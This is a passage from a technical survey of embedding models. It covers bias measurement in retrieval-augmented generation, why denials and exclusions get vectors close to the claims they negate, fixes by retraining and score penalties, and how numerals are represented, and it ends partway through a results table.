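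Neither study isolates the effect of the embedding model. If a collection contains only stereotypes, any search method will return stereotypes, and Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala found that the choice of method mattered less than the documents. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, varied the embedding model while keeping the documents and language model fixed. They asked questions for which either a man or a woman could be a correct answer, such as one about a famous athlete who broke several records. Their score is the share of results about women minus the share about men, so −1 means that every result is about men. It measures how well each group is represented, not whether the answers repeat a stereotype.

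By further training, they made embedding models that ranged from favouring men to favouring women, and connected 20 of them to each of six language models. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the score of the whole system, $E$ that of the retrieved documents and $L$ that of the language model without retrieval. The sensitivity $s$ measures how much of a change in $E$ reaches the answers, and $\varepsilon$ covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. Suppose $L$ is −0.4, $s$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is zero. With a balanced embedding model, $E$ is zero and the system still scores −0.4. For the system to score zero, $E$ must be 0.8, which means retrieving mostly documents about women.

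In practice, Kim and colleagues found that the best embedding model for a balanced system was usually biased in the opposite direction to the language model. An embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the gender bias of a language model with 405 billion. But the correction is specific to that pair, so if the company later switches to a language model with a different $L$ or $s$, the same embedding model could make the system favour women or leave it favouring men.

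### How a lower average can mislead

Most of the scores above are averages of positive and negative values, so they can be near zero for more than one reason. In Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala's formula, a model scores 0 if it always answers "unknown", but also if it always guesses and chooses the stereotyped answer half the time. The researchers therefore report accuracy as well.

*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) examines this problem in ten language models. It measures sentence probabilities rather than distances between embeddings, but the same reasoning applies to any averaged bias score. Each of 362 test items offers a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation. The score is 0.5 if the two are equally probable under the model, and higher if the stereotyped one is more probable. The average was 0.536 in English. When the items were translated into seven other languages, every model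 scored lower in every language than in English, and the average fell to 0.506 in Hindi. An auditor might conclude that the models are less biased in Hindi.

Kumar first checked whether the drop was noise by rewording the English items without changing their meaning. This typically moved a model's average by 0.008, compared with 0.030 for translation into Hindi, so the drop was real. But the scores of individual items did not move closer to 0.5. Their average distance from it was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in the other languages, except Hindi, where it was 0.08 only because Hindi sentences are longer and the method averages over their length. The models still had clear preferences on individual items, but these cancelled out more often in the average, as scores of 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5.

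The preferences also changed. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording in English, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Unreliable measurement in the new language is unlikely to explain this, at least for Hindi and Spanish, where rewording a translated item gave correlations of 0.84 and 0.82. Mistranslation isn't the main reason either, because the correlation was still only 0.27 among translations that a language model judged faithful. The models may hold different stereotypes in Hindi, or the translated items may no longer express the original ones. Kumar's data cannot distinguish these possibilities, but neither would justify calling the models fairer in Hindi.

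A programming error can also lower a score. In one public version of a dataset that Kumar used, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, but it is easy to assume the reverse. When Kumar deliberately made this kind of labelling mistake, the English average fell to 0.49, and the real differences between languages seemed to disappear.

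## Negation: why “safe” and “not safe” get similar vectors

Association causes a different problem when a text denies something, because a denial mentions the same things as the claim it denies. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used MPNet, a common text embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with several other sentences. The cosine similarity was 0.81 for "Global warming is a hoax" and only 0.78 for "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

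Researchers use "negation" for at least three relations. Opposites, or antonyms, are single words such as "hot" and "cold". Sentence negation reverses a claim, as in "the ladder is not safe". Exclusion specifies what a search should leave out, as in "hotels without a pool". These relations differ in what counts as an error. A search about a ladder's safety should also find statements that it is not safe, but a search for hotels without a pool should not return hotels that have one. "Hot" and "cold" belong together in a list of words about temperature, but replacing one with the other in a sentence reverses its meaning.

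### Why opposites have similar contexts

People use "hot" and "cold" for the same things, such as weather, water and coffee, so similar words appear around both. An embedding that infers meaning from context therefore places them close together. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found that the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a GloVe embedding were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". They wanted to use such neighbours as rephrasings in a dialogue system for finding restaurants, where confusing "cheaper" with "pricey" would be a serious mistake.

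Linguists knew of the problem before word2vec. *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction* (Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu, 2016) describes a 2003 method that used phrases such as "from X to Y" and "either X or Y" to filter opposites out of a list of similar words. The method worked because writers use these phrases much more for opposites than for synonyms.

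Opposites appear in slightly different contexts. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, "issue" appears with both "formal" and "informal", but "conception" appears only with "formal" and its synonyms, and "rumor" only with "informal" and its synonyms. Ordinary word2vec vectors reflect these differences weakly. When the researchers used cosines to separate antonym pairs from synonym pairs, the area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.64 and 0.66. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen synonym pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

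Nguyen and colleagues then added a term to word2vec's training that uses dictionary lists to contrast synonyms with antonyms in every context. The AUC rose to 0.90 for adjectives, 0.81 for verbs and 0.72 for nouns. They do not report removing the test pairs from the dictionary lists, so some of the improvement may come from pairs that were also used in training.

Counter-fitting, the method of Mrkšić and colleagues, needs no retraining. It starts from finished vectors and moves them a little at a time to reduce this total:

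$$\sum_{(u,w)\in A}\max\big(0,\,1-d'(u,w)\big)+\sum_{(u,w)\in S}d'(u,w)+\sum_{(i,j)\in N}\max\big(0,\,d'(i,j)-d(i,j)\big)$$

Here $d$ is one minus the cosine between two words' vectors in the original embedding, and $d'$ is the same quantity after the change. The sum over the antonym pairs $A$ pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles. The sum over the synonym pairs $S$ pulls synonyms together. The last sum penalises separating the pairs $N$ that were originally close neighbours, so that the embedding keeps most of the information it gained from text.

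The researchers tested the result on SimLex-999, 999 word pairs that people had rated for similarity of meaning rather than association. The Spearman correlation between GloVe's cosines and the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Antonyms from the dictionary WordNet helped more than synonyms, raising the correlation to 0.52 on their own, compared with 0.46 for synonyms alone. The procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop. In the restaurant dialogue system, accuracy improved less, from 72.5 to 73.4.

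Counter-fitting needs a list of antonyms. Mrkšić and colleagues had 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. Some unlisted pairs also improved, because moving one word affects its neighbours. The method pushes antonyms to a right angle, which is the usual angle between unrelated words, so "hot" and "cold" end up looking unrelated instead of opposite. This works for finding rephrasings, but not for finding everything about temperature. Better word vectors also don't settle how to represent "not hot", which has no entry in the vocabulary.

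### What averaging does to "not"

Suppose a program represents a sentence by adding its word vectors, which gives the same direction as averaging them. Treat "the drug is safe" as four vectors of length one, all at right angles to each other. Their sum has length $\sqrt4=2$. Adding "not" as a fifth such vector gives a sum of length $\sqrt5$, and the two sums share four words, so

$$\cos=\frac{4}{2\sqrt5}\approx 0.89$$

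Replacing "drug" with "toy" instead leaves only three words in common, and both sums have length 2, so the cosine is 3/4, or 0.75. The denial therefore moves the vector less than the change of topic. A restatement in new words moves it further still:

| Compared with "the drug is safe" | Relation | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| the drug is not safe | denial | 0.89 |
| the toy is safe | change of topic | 0.75 |
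| the medicine is harmless | restatement | 0.50 |

Real synonyms have similar vectors rather than vectors at right angles. If "drug" and "medicine" have a cosine of 0.7, and so do "safe" and "harmless", the restatement's cosine rises to (2 + 0.7 + 0.7)/4 = 0.85, which is still lower than the denial's. A denial that uses an opposite instead of "not" is even closer to the original. If "safe" and "dangerous" also have a cosine of 0.7, the cosine between "the drug is dangerous" and the original is (3 + 0.7)/4, or about 0.93.

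Longer sentences follow the same pattern. In a sentence of $n$ words, adding a word lowers the cosine by about $1/(2n)$, and replacing one lowers it by $1/n$, because a replacement also removes a word.

Trained encoders can better distinguish "safe" from "not safe", because "not" also changes the vectors of the other words and contrastive training can push the vectors of contradictory sentences apart. But neither guarantees that "not" will affect the sentence vector more than any other small word.

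Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, tested this by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" at a random place in a sentence. They measured the cosine between each altered sentence and the original, then compared the cosines for "not" with those for the article. If "not" has a special effect, the two distributions should hardly overlap. For a Dutch version of BERT and short Dutch descriptions of job skills, the overlap was only 2%, and "not" moved the vectors further than the article did. On Dutch web text, the overlap was 9% for short sentences and 29% when longer ones were included, as one would expect if each word has less influence in a longer sentence. With fastText, which averages static vectors, the overlap on the job skills was 67%, and the article moved the vectors more than "not" did.

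So some encoders do treat "not" as more than an extra word. The test is crude, though, because many of the random insertions are ungrammatical. A version of MPNet also gave some cosines near −1 when a single word was added. Keuren and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to word position, but the result is hard to reconcile with the cosines of about 0.8 that Truong and colleagues measured with MPNet, so the set-up may have been faulty.

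### Denials against paraphrases

A more common test is whether a model places a sentence closer to its denial or to a paraphrase. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A program made a negated copy of the first sentence in each pair. Cao then checked whether the first sentence lay closer to this copy or to its original partner, using eight general-purpose text embedding models:

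| Human rating of the original pair | Share of cases where the negated copy was closer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 99% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 52% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 23% |

Only the last row clearly shows errors. A pair rated near 0 covers two different topics, so the first sentence should be closer to its own denial than to its partner. In the last row, however, the two sentences mean almost the same thing, and the models still placed the denial closer in nearly a quarter of cases. One such pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". One model gave this pair a cosine of 0.88, but gave the first sentence and its denial 0.96.

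*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tests which changes in meaning embedding models miss. Its program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into a sentence. A filter kept only the results that a separate model judged to contradict the original, and two human checkers agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of a sample. Across 29 embedding models, the altered sentence was at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was in 29% of cases for negation, 31% for antonyms, 21% for swapped roles ("the tiger bites the snake" for "the snake bites the tiger"), and 9% when a more general word replaced a specific one.

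Newer models tend to do better. Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a test that combines negation with antonyms, so a model must recognise that denying a word's opposite can preserve the meaning. The model chooses from three candidate paraphrases, so guessing would score 33%. Two older models averaged 33%, and the eight general-purpose models averaged 59%. The best model tested, which is built on a large language model, scored 82%. Two other models built on language models scored only 55% and 59%, so the base model alone does not explain the high score.

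### Denials and exclusions in search

NevIR, a 2024 benchmark, tests negation in retrieval. As Truong and colleagues describe it, each item has two contrasting queries and two documents, one for each query. The model gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing would therefore score 25%, but MPNet scored 8%.

A score below chance may look as though the model had understood negation backwards, but it has a simpler explanation. With query vectors $q_1$ and $q_2$ and document vectors $d_1$ and $d_2$, success requires

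$$q_1\cdot(d_1-d_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad q_2\cdot(d_1-d_2)<0$$

If the two queries have nearly the same vector, both products usually have the same sign. The model then ranks the same document first for both queries, which is right for one and wrong for the other, so it gets no credit. A model that ignored negation would score 0%, not 25%. MPNet's 8% therefore means the difference between the queries seldom changed the order of the documents.

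The ExcluIR benchmark contains queries that exclude something, such as a request for the actor Errol Sitahal's films other than a named one. *E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) ran 3,452 of these queries against 90,406 documents with four current embedding models. The top five results included the right document for about 94% of queries, but they also included the document the user had asked to leave out for between 73% and 89% of queries. Naming something to exclude it still adds it to the query's vector, and the models had no reliable way to make that mention count against a document.

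Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, reversed claims in the documents and left the queries unchanged. They used a language model to rewrite passages to support the opposite claim, for example changing a statement that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" to one that it "often remains elevated". They then checked which version scored higher for the original topic in 63,372 pairs of original and edited documents. When the edit changed less than 2% of the document, two current embedding models scored the original higher in 58% and 56% of pairs, with almost no difference between the scores. BM25, an older method that matches words, scored the original higher in 84%.

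Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes a document from its reversed version much better than embedding models do. But the query is neutral on the topic, so both versions may be relevant, and scoring them equally is not necessarily a mistake. BM25 doesn't represent negation either, and may favour the original because the edit removed a query word. The near-zero differences in the embedding scores do confirm that reversing one claim in a long document hardly changes its vector.

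Models that match text with sounds have the same difficulty. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about recordings. When the correct option described sounds that were present, the models chose it in 67% to 85% of cases on one dataset. When the correct option stated that a sound was absent, they chose it in about 1% of cases or fewer, although guessing would give 25%. That option names a sound the recording does not contain, so a model that only matches named sounds will nearly always choose a different one.

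Kuan and Lee tested whether the text vectors were responsible by comparing descriptions of the form "P, with Y" and "P, with no Y", where P and Y are sounds. They used 1,000 controlled items and five versions of a model called CLAP. Adding "no" moved the text vector only 30% as far as replacing one of the sounds with another. On a similarity scale where unrelated descriptions score 0 and paraphrases score 1, the affirmative and negative versions scored 1.07, which means they were slightly more similar than paraphrases.

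A model that simply averaged its word vectors could produce a figure like 30%. In the averaging example, adding "not" to "the drug is safe" moved the vector by 0.11, measured as one minus the cosine, and replacing one word moved it by 0.25, a ratio of 42%. Replacing two words, as in a change from "dog barking" to "rain falling", would make the ratio 21%. The 30% finding shows that these models give negation no special weight, but some of the gap comes from comparing a very small edit with a larger one.

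### The word-overlap confound

The same imbalance affects most comparisons of denials with paraphrases. Writers usually deny a sentence by adding or changing a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. A test built from such sentences cannot show whether a model has missed the negation or is responding to the number of shared words. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) measured how much this imbalance matters.

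Frias measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "The drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" share four of five distinct words, which gives 0.8. "This medicine causes no harm" shares no words with "the drug is safe", which gives 0. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentence, and full restatements had an average of 0.06.

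The remedy was to write four variants of each original sentence. Two keep its meaning and two reverse it, and each pair contains one variant with many shared words and one with few. For "the drug is safe", the set might look like this:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | the drug is quite safe | this medicine causes no harm |
| Opposite meaning | the drug is not safe | this medicine injures patients |

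The usual test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one, so wording and meaning change together. Comparing cells within a column holds the wording roughly constant.

Frias ran both comparisons on 20 original sentences with nine configurations of seven embedding models. In the unmatched comparison, reversals moved the vector less than restatements in all 180 cases, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. When overlap was matched, reversals moved it more than restatements in 29 of 36 cases. The 36 cases are the combinations of nine configurations, two tasks and two overlap levels (high and low).

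The AUC, here the probability that a pair with the same meaning has a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings, changed just as much. In the unmatched design, it was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of configuration and task, and never above 0.04. Those figures alone would suggest that the models treat opposite meanings as more similar than shared ones. In the matched design, the same configurations scored between 0.44 and 0.82. When Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases with high overlap, the two best models reached 0.79 to 0.90, but some configurations stayed at chance.

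The samples are small, with ten pairs per task in each cell. One person labelled them, and a single language model generated the text. The 36 comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same sentences and some of the configurations are variants of one model. Still, the effect reversed direction when only the overlap changed, which is strong evidence that the unmatched comparison was measuring wording.

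Two datasets in the study by Li and colleagues support this. In one, paraphrases shared most of their words (an average similarity of 0.9 between their word counts), and in the other far fewer (0.4). MPNet scored 0.90 on the first dataset and 0.69 on the second, while the lowest-ranked model overall fell from 0.89 to 0.34. The same program produced the denials for both datasets, and the main difference was how far the true paraphrases differed from the original wording.

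Cao's comparison has the same flaw, because a negated copy shares nearly every word with its source and the human-written partner does not. The audio study's comparison with paraphrases also has it, since the study describes no matching for word overlap. NevIR largely avoids the problem by testing both queries on the same two documents. The test that adds "not" or an article also largely avoids it.

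Controlling for overlap changes the explanation of the errors but does not eliminate them. Overlap is not matched in real collections, because people deny things in a few words and restate them in many. Even in Frias's matched material, cosines separated high-overlap pairs from low-overlap pairs almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.975 for every configuration, but separated agreement from contradiction much less well. A search system that uses these cosines will still tend to rank a close denial above a loose paraphrase, although the vectors of many models contain some information that distinguishes the two.

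### Is negation missing or outweighed?

Researchers disagree about whether negation is missing from a vector or is present but doesn't affect the result. Kuan and Lee think it is missing, and describe the failure as a fundamental flaw in how the models represent text. Alshehri, Yang and colleagues argue in *Similarity Is Not Logic* (July 2026) that it is present but has no effect. Their paper examines CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space.

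Given a caption such as "a dog", CLIP scores a picture with the object above one without it 88% of the time, averaged over many kinds of object. But "no dog" ranks pictures in almost the same order as "a dog", with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. For captions of the form "no X", CLIP scores a picture without the object above one with it only 11% of the time.

Alshehri and colleagues looked for a trace of the negation by subtracting the vector for each object's name from the vector for the same name with "not" in front. The differences pointed in similar directions for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62, which would not happen if the model ignored "not". Ranking pictures along this shared direction put a picture without the object above one with it 70% of the time, so the direction captured some of the meaning of "not".

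They then split the caption's vector into a part along the object's vector and a remainder $r$. Suppose "a dog" and "no dog" have a cosine of 0.9. For vectors of length one,

$$v_{\text{no dog}}=0.9\,v_{\text{dog}}+r$$

and the length of $r$ is $\sqrt{1-0.81}$, or 0.44. The score of a picture is its dot product with both parts added together. The large part raises the score of any picture with a dog, and the remainder is too weak to reverse this. When the researchers multiplied $r$ by a growing factor, accuracy on "no X" rose from 12% to about 66%. Carrying this to the limit amounts to projecting the named object out of the query.

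Amplifying the remainder did not help with captions such as "neither a dog nor a cat", because the remainder alone ranked the pictures correctly only 17% of the time. It seemed to represent dogs and cats as the subject, not their absence. The evidence that CLIP encodes negation therefore applies only to simple denials, and even for those, 70% is well below the 88% it achieves in detecting objects.

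The audio results are also compatible with a weak trace of negation in the text vectors. Kuan and Lee measured how much higher a recording with the named sound scored than a matched recording without it. The difference was 0.072 for the affirmative description and 0.018 for the negative one. Adding "no" cut the difference by three quarters but did not reverse it. The difference would not have shrunk if the text vectors contained nothing about the negation.

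Evidence from text embeddings comes from a method that Cao developed. It multiplies each number in the vector by a fixed weight, chosen from examples of a sentence, a paraphrase and a denial. If $v_k$ is the average amount that position $k$ adds to the paraphrase's cosine minus the amount it adds to the denial's, rescaled so that the largest value is 1, the weight is

$$w_k=\frac{e^{a v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a v_j}}$$

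where $a$ controls how strongly the method favours useful positions. Weights learned from just 200 examples raised the average of the eight general-purpose models on SemAntoNeg from 59% to 74%. Multiplying numbers by fixed weights cannot put anything into a vector that was not there before. The original vectors must therefore have held the information, and ordinary cosine similarity gave it too little influence.

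These results suggest that many models encode simple negation but other features outweigh it. This does not hold for complex denials, or for every model, since some of Frias's configurations remained at chance with matched wording.

### Repairs by training, and what they cost

Trainers can supply the examples that most training data lack. Truong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write four kinds of negation and two hedged versions for each of 31,000 sentences. A hedged version of "I will go to school" is "I will probably go to school". Contrastive training then moved each sentence's vector closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negations. Hedges and negations are both small edits, so the model could not tell them apart by counting shared words.

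The table compares the resulting model, HedgeMPNet, with MPNet and with NegMPNet, an earlier model trained on simpler negations. The last two columns come from MTEB, a collection of 56 general tests:

| Model | NevIR (chance 25) | ExcluIR (chance 50) | MTEB average | MTEB retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 8.1 | 69.3 | 58.8 | 43.1 |
| NegMPNet | 18.1 | 46.8 | 56.8 | 36.1 |
| HedgeMPNet | 40.6 | 73.1 | 57.1 | 35.8 |

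The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39, while the cosine with "There is no doubt that global warming is real" rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Truong and colleagues say that general performance stayed comparable, and the average score fell by less than two points. But the retrieval score fell by more than seven points, a serious loss for anyone who wants to use the model for search. The negation examples caused most of that loss. In a smaller set of tests, training on them alone lowered the retrieval score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training on hedges alone left it unchanged.

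Some loss may be unavoidable when one vector is used for both search and contradiction checks, because search needs a claim and its denial close together and contradiction checks need them apart. Improving how a model handles one kind of negation can also make it worse at another. NegMPNet's training raised its NevIR score but pushed its score on exclusion below chance.

Training an adapter, a small set of weights added to a large model, takes less computation than training the whole model because the original weights stay fixed. Truong and colleagues trained one for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a language model that read a query and two documents together and picked the more relevant one. It scored 74% on NevIR before this training and 78% with the adapter. Its score on school arithmetic problems fell from 75% to 67%, mostly because it set up the right equations but calculated them wrongly. The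 high starting score on NevIR shows how much reading the texts together helps, though this is practical only for a short list of documents.

Cao's weights involve a smaller trade-off. When learned from simple negations, they raised the average accuracy in choosing a paraphrase over a denial from 77% to 82%, and lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings from 0.87 to 0.86. The original vectors remain available for other tasks, but the user must decide which tasks need the weights. Weights learned from simple negations also raised scores on SemAntoNeg by only about two points.

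### Repairs that change the score

For exclusions, a program can leave the vectors alone and subtract a penalty. Kim and colleagues have a language model extract the excluded part of a query. From "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport", it extracts "Dayton International Airport". The score of a document $d$ for the query $q$ with the excluded part $t$ is then

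$$S(d)=s(d,q)-\beta\,s(d,t)$$

where $s$ is the similarity score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. These are the shares of queries for which each document appeared in the top five:

| $\beta$ | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large: right document | excluded document | Qwen3-Embedding-4B: right document | excluded document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 89% | 94% | 74% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 81% | 94% | 64% |
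| 0.2 | 94% | 69% | 94% | 54% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 54% | 94% | 43% |

Up to this strength, the penalty barely reduced recall, but the excluded document still appeared for about half of the queries. Raising $\beta$ to 1 cut that to between 3% and 4%, averaged over result lists of several lengths, but the right document then appeared for only 78% to 84% of queries. The penalty also lowers the rank of correct documents that mention the excluded item in passing, such as a film's page that lists an excluded actor. The method needs a call to a language model for each query and a second score for each document.

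If the scores are dot products, subtracting them has the same effect as changing the query from $q$ to $q-\beta t$, because $q\cdot d-\beta\,t\cdot d=(q-\beta t)\cdot d$. Kuan and Lee did this for sounds, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.2. The best of their models improved from 44% to 55% on the multiple-choice questions. In searches across a whole collection, the share of queries with the right recording in the top five rose by only one or two points on average.

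Alshehri and colleagues handle the logic outside the embedding. A language model splits the query into concepts and marks each as wanted or unwanted. CLIP estimates the probability $p$ that each concept is in the picture, and the program uses $1-p$ for the unwanted ones. Ranking pictures by $1-p$ exactly reverses their ranking by $p$, so accuracy on "no X" rose from 11% to 89%. Five versions of CLIP with further training, most of them aimed at negation, scored only 9% to 19%.

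To handle full captions, the researchers used these probabilities to correct CLIP's ordinary score. On their own test of logical queries, accuracy rose from 58% to 86%, and ordinary image search was almost unaffected. However, the program must encode every concept separately, and it cannot help when CLIP fails to recognise an object. Accuracy was only 76% on queries with at least one object that CLIP was poor at detecting.

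Penalties of this kind work better for exclusions than for denials. If someone searches for evidence that a ladder is not safe, a penalty on "the ladder is safe" would lower the rank of every document about the ladder's safety, including an inspection report that found a fault.

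## Number: how embeddings represent quantities

Changing one numeral can alter a sentence as much as adding "not". "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times the first. Numerals, written as "50" or "fifty", name quantities, while grammatical number is the difference between singular and plural forms such as "tablet" and "tablets". Embeddings represent grammatical number fairly regularly but do much worse with quantities.

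### Singular and plural

A plural's vector usually lies close to its singular's, which is why the analogy program could answer "apples" to a question about "apple" and gender. In *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization*, Shafaei-Bajestan, Moradipour-Tari and colleagues (2022) found that the difference between the two vectors in word2vec varies with the kind of thing named. The differences for animals resemble each other, and so do those for people, but the two groups differ. Adding pens − pen to banana therefore does not give exactly bananas. The researchers suggest that the variation reflects the different ways things occur together, such as cars in traffic jams and oranges in piles.

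They sorted 11,749 nouns into 411 classes, such as fruit and vehicles, and calculated the average difference between singular and plural vectors for each class. When the singular was excluded as an answer, the word nearest to the singular's vector was the correct plural for 61% of nouns. Adding the average difference over all nouns raised this to 70%, and adding the average for the noun's class raised it to 79%. The averages included the nouns being tested, which inflates the last figure somewhat because some classes have only five members. When the singular was allowed as an answer, adding the overall average always gave the singular, and adding the class average gave the plural for only 42 nouns. Averaging differences that point in various directions produces a vector too short to get from "banana" to "bananas".

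Language models also use grammatical number when they generate text. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) examined Pythia-70M, a small language model, with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a short list of active features. When they removed the plural features from the subject of a phrase like "the men in the park", the model continued with "is" instead of "are". Removing singular features had less effect, so the model seems to mark plurals and treat the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results. Predicting text often requires this distinction because the form of the next verb depends on it, whereas far fewer predictions depend on whether a dose was 47 or 48 milligrams.

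### Why numerals are harder

People write "5" and "50" before the same units and in the same kinds of sentence, so embeddings learned from context have little information to distinguish them. Context does reveal a number's rough size, however. *Exploring Numeracy in Word Embeddings* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2019) examined which words follow numbers in a million sentences. Month names and "percent" typically followed numbers from 1 to 10, while "census" and "election" typically followed numbers above 1,000, many of which are years.

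Most numerals are also rare. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), round numbers, small integers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, while long numbers seldom appear. Jiang, Nian and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning Numeral Embedding* that numerals make up 6.15% of the distinct tokens in the English Wikipedia but only 3.79% of the vocabulary of a GloVe embedding trained partly on it. Many static embeddings replace every word missing from their vocabulary with the same placeholder, so two rare numerals can get identical vectors.

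Newer models avoid the placeholder by cutting unfamiliar words into pieces, but they then have to work out a number's value from the pieces and their order. The tokenizer, the program that does the cutting, may turn "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100".

Bolukbasi and colleagues could not have run into these difficulties in their 2016 study of gender bias, because they discarded every word that contained a digit. Spelled-out numerals such as "fifty" could have remained, but they did not test whether the vectors for these words reflected their values.

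### What averaging does to a dose

Suppose a program averages word vectors of length one, and that the numerals "5" and "50" have a cosine of 0.8 while all other pairs of different words are at right angles. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" share two words, so

$$\cos=\frac{1+0.8+1}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt3}=\frac{2.8}{3}\approx 0.93$$

The original dose can also be written in grams, as "take 0.005 g". If "mg" and "g" have a cosine of 0.8, and "5" and "0.005" a cosine of 0.3, the cosine between the two instructions is (1 + 0.3 + 0.8)/3, or 0.70. The tenfold overdose would therefore be closer to the original instruction than the same dose in grams would be. As with "not", the change has even less effect in a longer sentence. In a ten-word instruction, changing "5" to "50" would leave a cosine of 0.98.

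### Neighbours and probes in 2019

Two studies from 2019 tested whether static embeddings contain the sizes of numbers and reached different conclusions. Naik and colleagues used three tests to check whether each of 2,260 numerals was close to the next number in the embedding. For "3", the strictest test requires "4" to be nearer than any other numeral. An easier one requires "4" to be nearer than "5", and the easiest requires it to be nearer than a much larger number such as "1000000".

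| Embedding | "4" nearest of all | "4" nearer than "5" | "4" nearer than "1000000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (6 billion tokens, 300 dimensions) | 18% | 63% | 84% |
| word2vec (context window of five) | 9% | 55% | 96% |
| Random vectors | 0.04% | 50% | 49% |

The column headings use "3" as the example, but the figures cover all the numerals. The embeddings separate small numbers from huge ones but are poor at finer distinctions, and even worse at matching digits with words. In the best embedding, a numeral was closer to its own word than to another number's word (for example, "3" was closer to "three" than to "four") only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

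Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained probes, which are small models that learn to read a property out of a vector. One probe picked the largest of five numbers of similar size from their vectors, and another estimated a number's value from its vector. The researchers trained each probe on 80% of the numbers in a range and tested it on the rest. With GloVe vectors for numbers from 0 to 999, the first probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second had a typical error of about 14, compared with 293 for random vectors. The researchers concluded that standard embeddings contain a surprising amount of numerical information.

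Both sets of results can be right, because a cosine gives every part of the vector a fixed say and a probe can learn to ignore most of it. Imagine an embedding in which the first entry is the number divided by 100 and the other two record whether the number is odd or even:

| Numeral | Vector |
|---|---|
| 3 | [0.03, 1, 0] |
| 4 | [0.04, 0, 1] |
| 5 | [0.05, 1, 0] |

A probe that reads the first entry recovers every value exactly. But by cosine similarity, "3" is almost identical to "5" and almost at right angles to "4", so the embedding fails even the easier comparison between "4" and "5". Naik and colleagues also got a more favourable result when they relaxed their method. Predicting a number's value from its nearest neighbours gave an $R^2$ of up to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. This is because the neighbours are often roughly the right size, even though they are seldom the correct numbers.

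When a model processes numerals character by character, a good probe score may only mean that the digits can still be recovered from its vectors. Wallace and colleagues also tested an untrained network of this kind, and a probe picked the largest number from its vectors 87% of the time, more often than from GloVe's. This explanation doesn't apply to GloVe and word2vec, which have no access to a word's spelling and must get their information from context. But the probes for these embeddings did not learn a general number line either. After training on numbers up to 150, the probe for GloVe picked the largest of five numbers between 151 and 160 only 19% of the time, no better than guessing.

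A probe can also miss numerical information in embeddings if it is designed for the wrong pattern. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the vectors of number tokens in many language models follow regular waves as the numbers increase. A probe designed for this pattern recovered the numbers almost perfectly, although one model, OLMo 2 32B, did not fit the pattern. A wave that repeats every ten numbers would help a model represent the last digit. It would also move "3" towards "13" and away from "8", which suits arithmetic better than comparing sizes.

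### Thirteen text embedding models

In search, numerals appear within sentences, and the system compares sentence embeddings by cosine similarity. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 text embedding models this way. They began with real questions about financial data, such as "Which stocks have a P/E ratio above 200?", and had a language model write versions with "above" and "below" swapped, giving 1,000 questions, half of each kind. For each question, the language model also wrote two answers that differed only in the number, here 220 and 180. An embedding model passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer than to the wrong one. The researchers made 17 more versions of the test with numbers in other formats, but left out questions about dates.

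Average accuracy was 0.54, and guessing would give 0.50. The models built on large language models averaged 0.56 and those of the BERT type 0.51. These are some of the results by format:

| Model | 8 | 0.8 | 8% | 3035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
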